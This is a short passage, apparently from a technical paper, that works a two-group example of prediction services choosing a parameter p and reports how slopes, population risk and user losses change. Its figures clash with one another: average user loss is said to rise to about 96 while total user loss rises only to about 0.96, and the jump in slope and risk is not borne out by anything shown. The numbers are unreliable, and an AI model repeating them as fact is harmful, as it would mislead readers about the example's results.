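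In the example with two groups, a service that learns the true outcomes from favourite services and sets $p=1$ moves its slope from 9 to about −0.80, which lowers its population risk from 99 to about 1.00. But its own users' average loss rises from 0 to about 96, and the total user loss rises from 0 to about 0.96. The services would not reach this point by descending the total user loss, and a service that aims only to reduce its current users' loss has no reason to move there.
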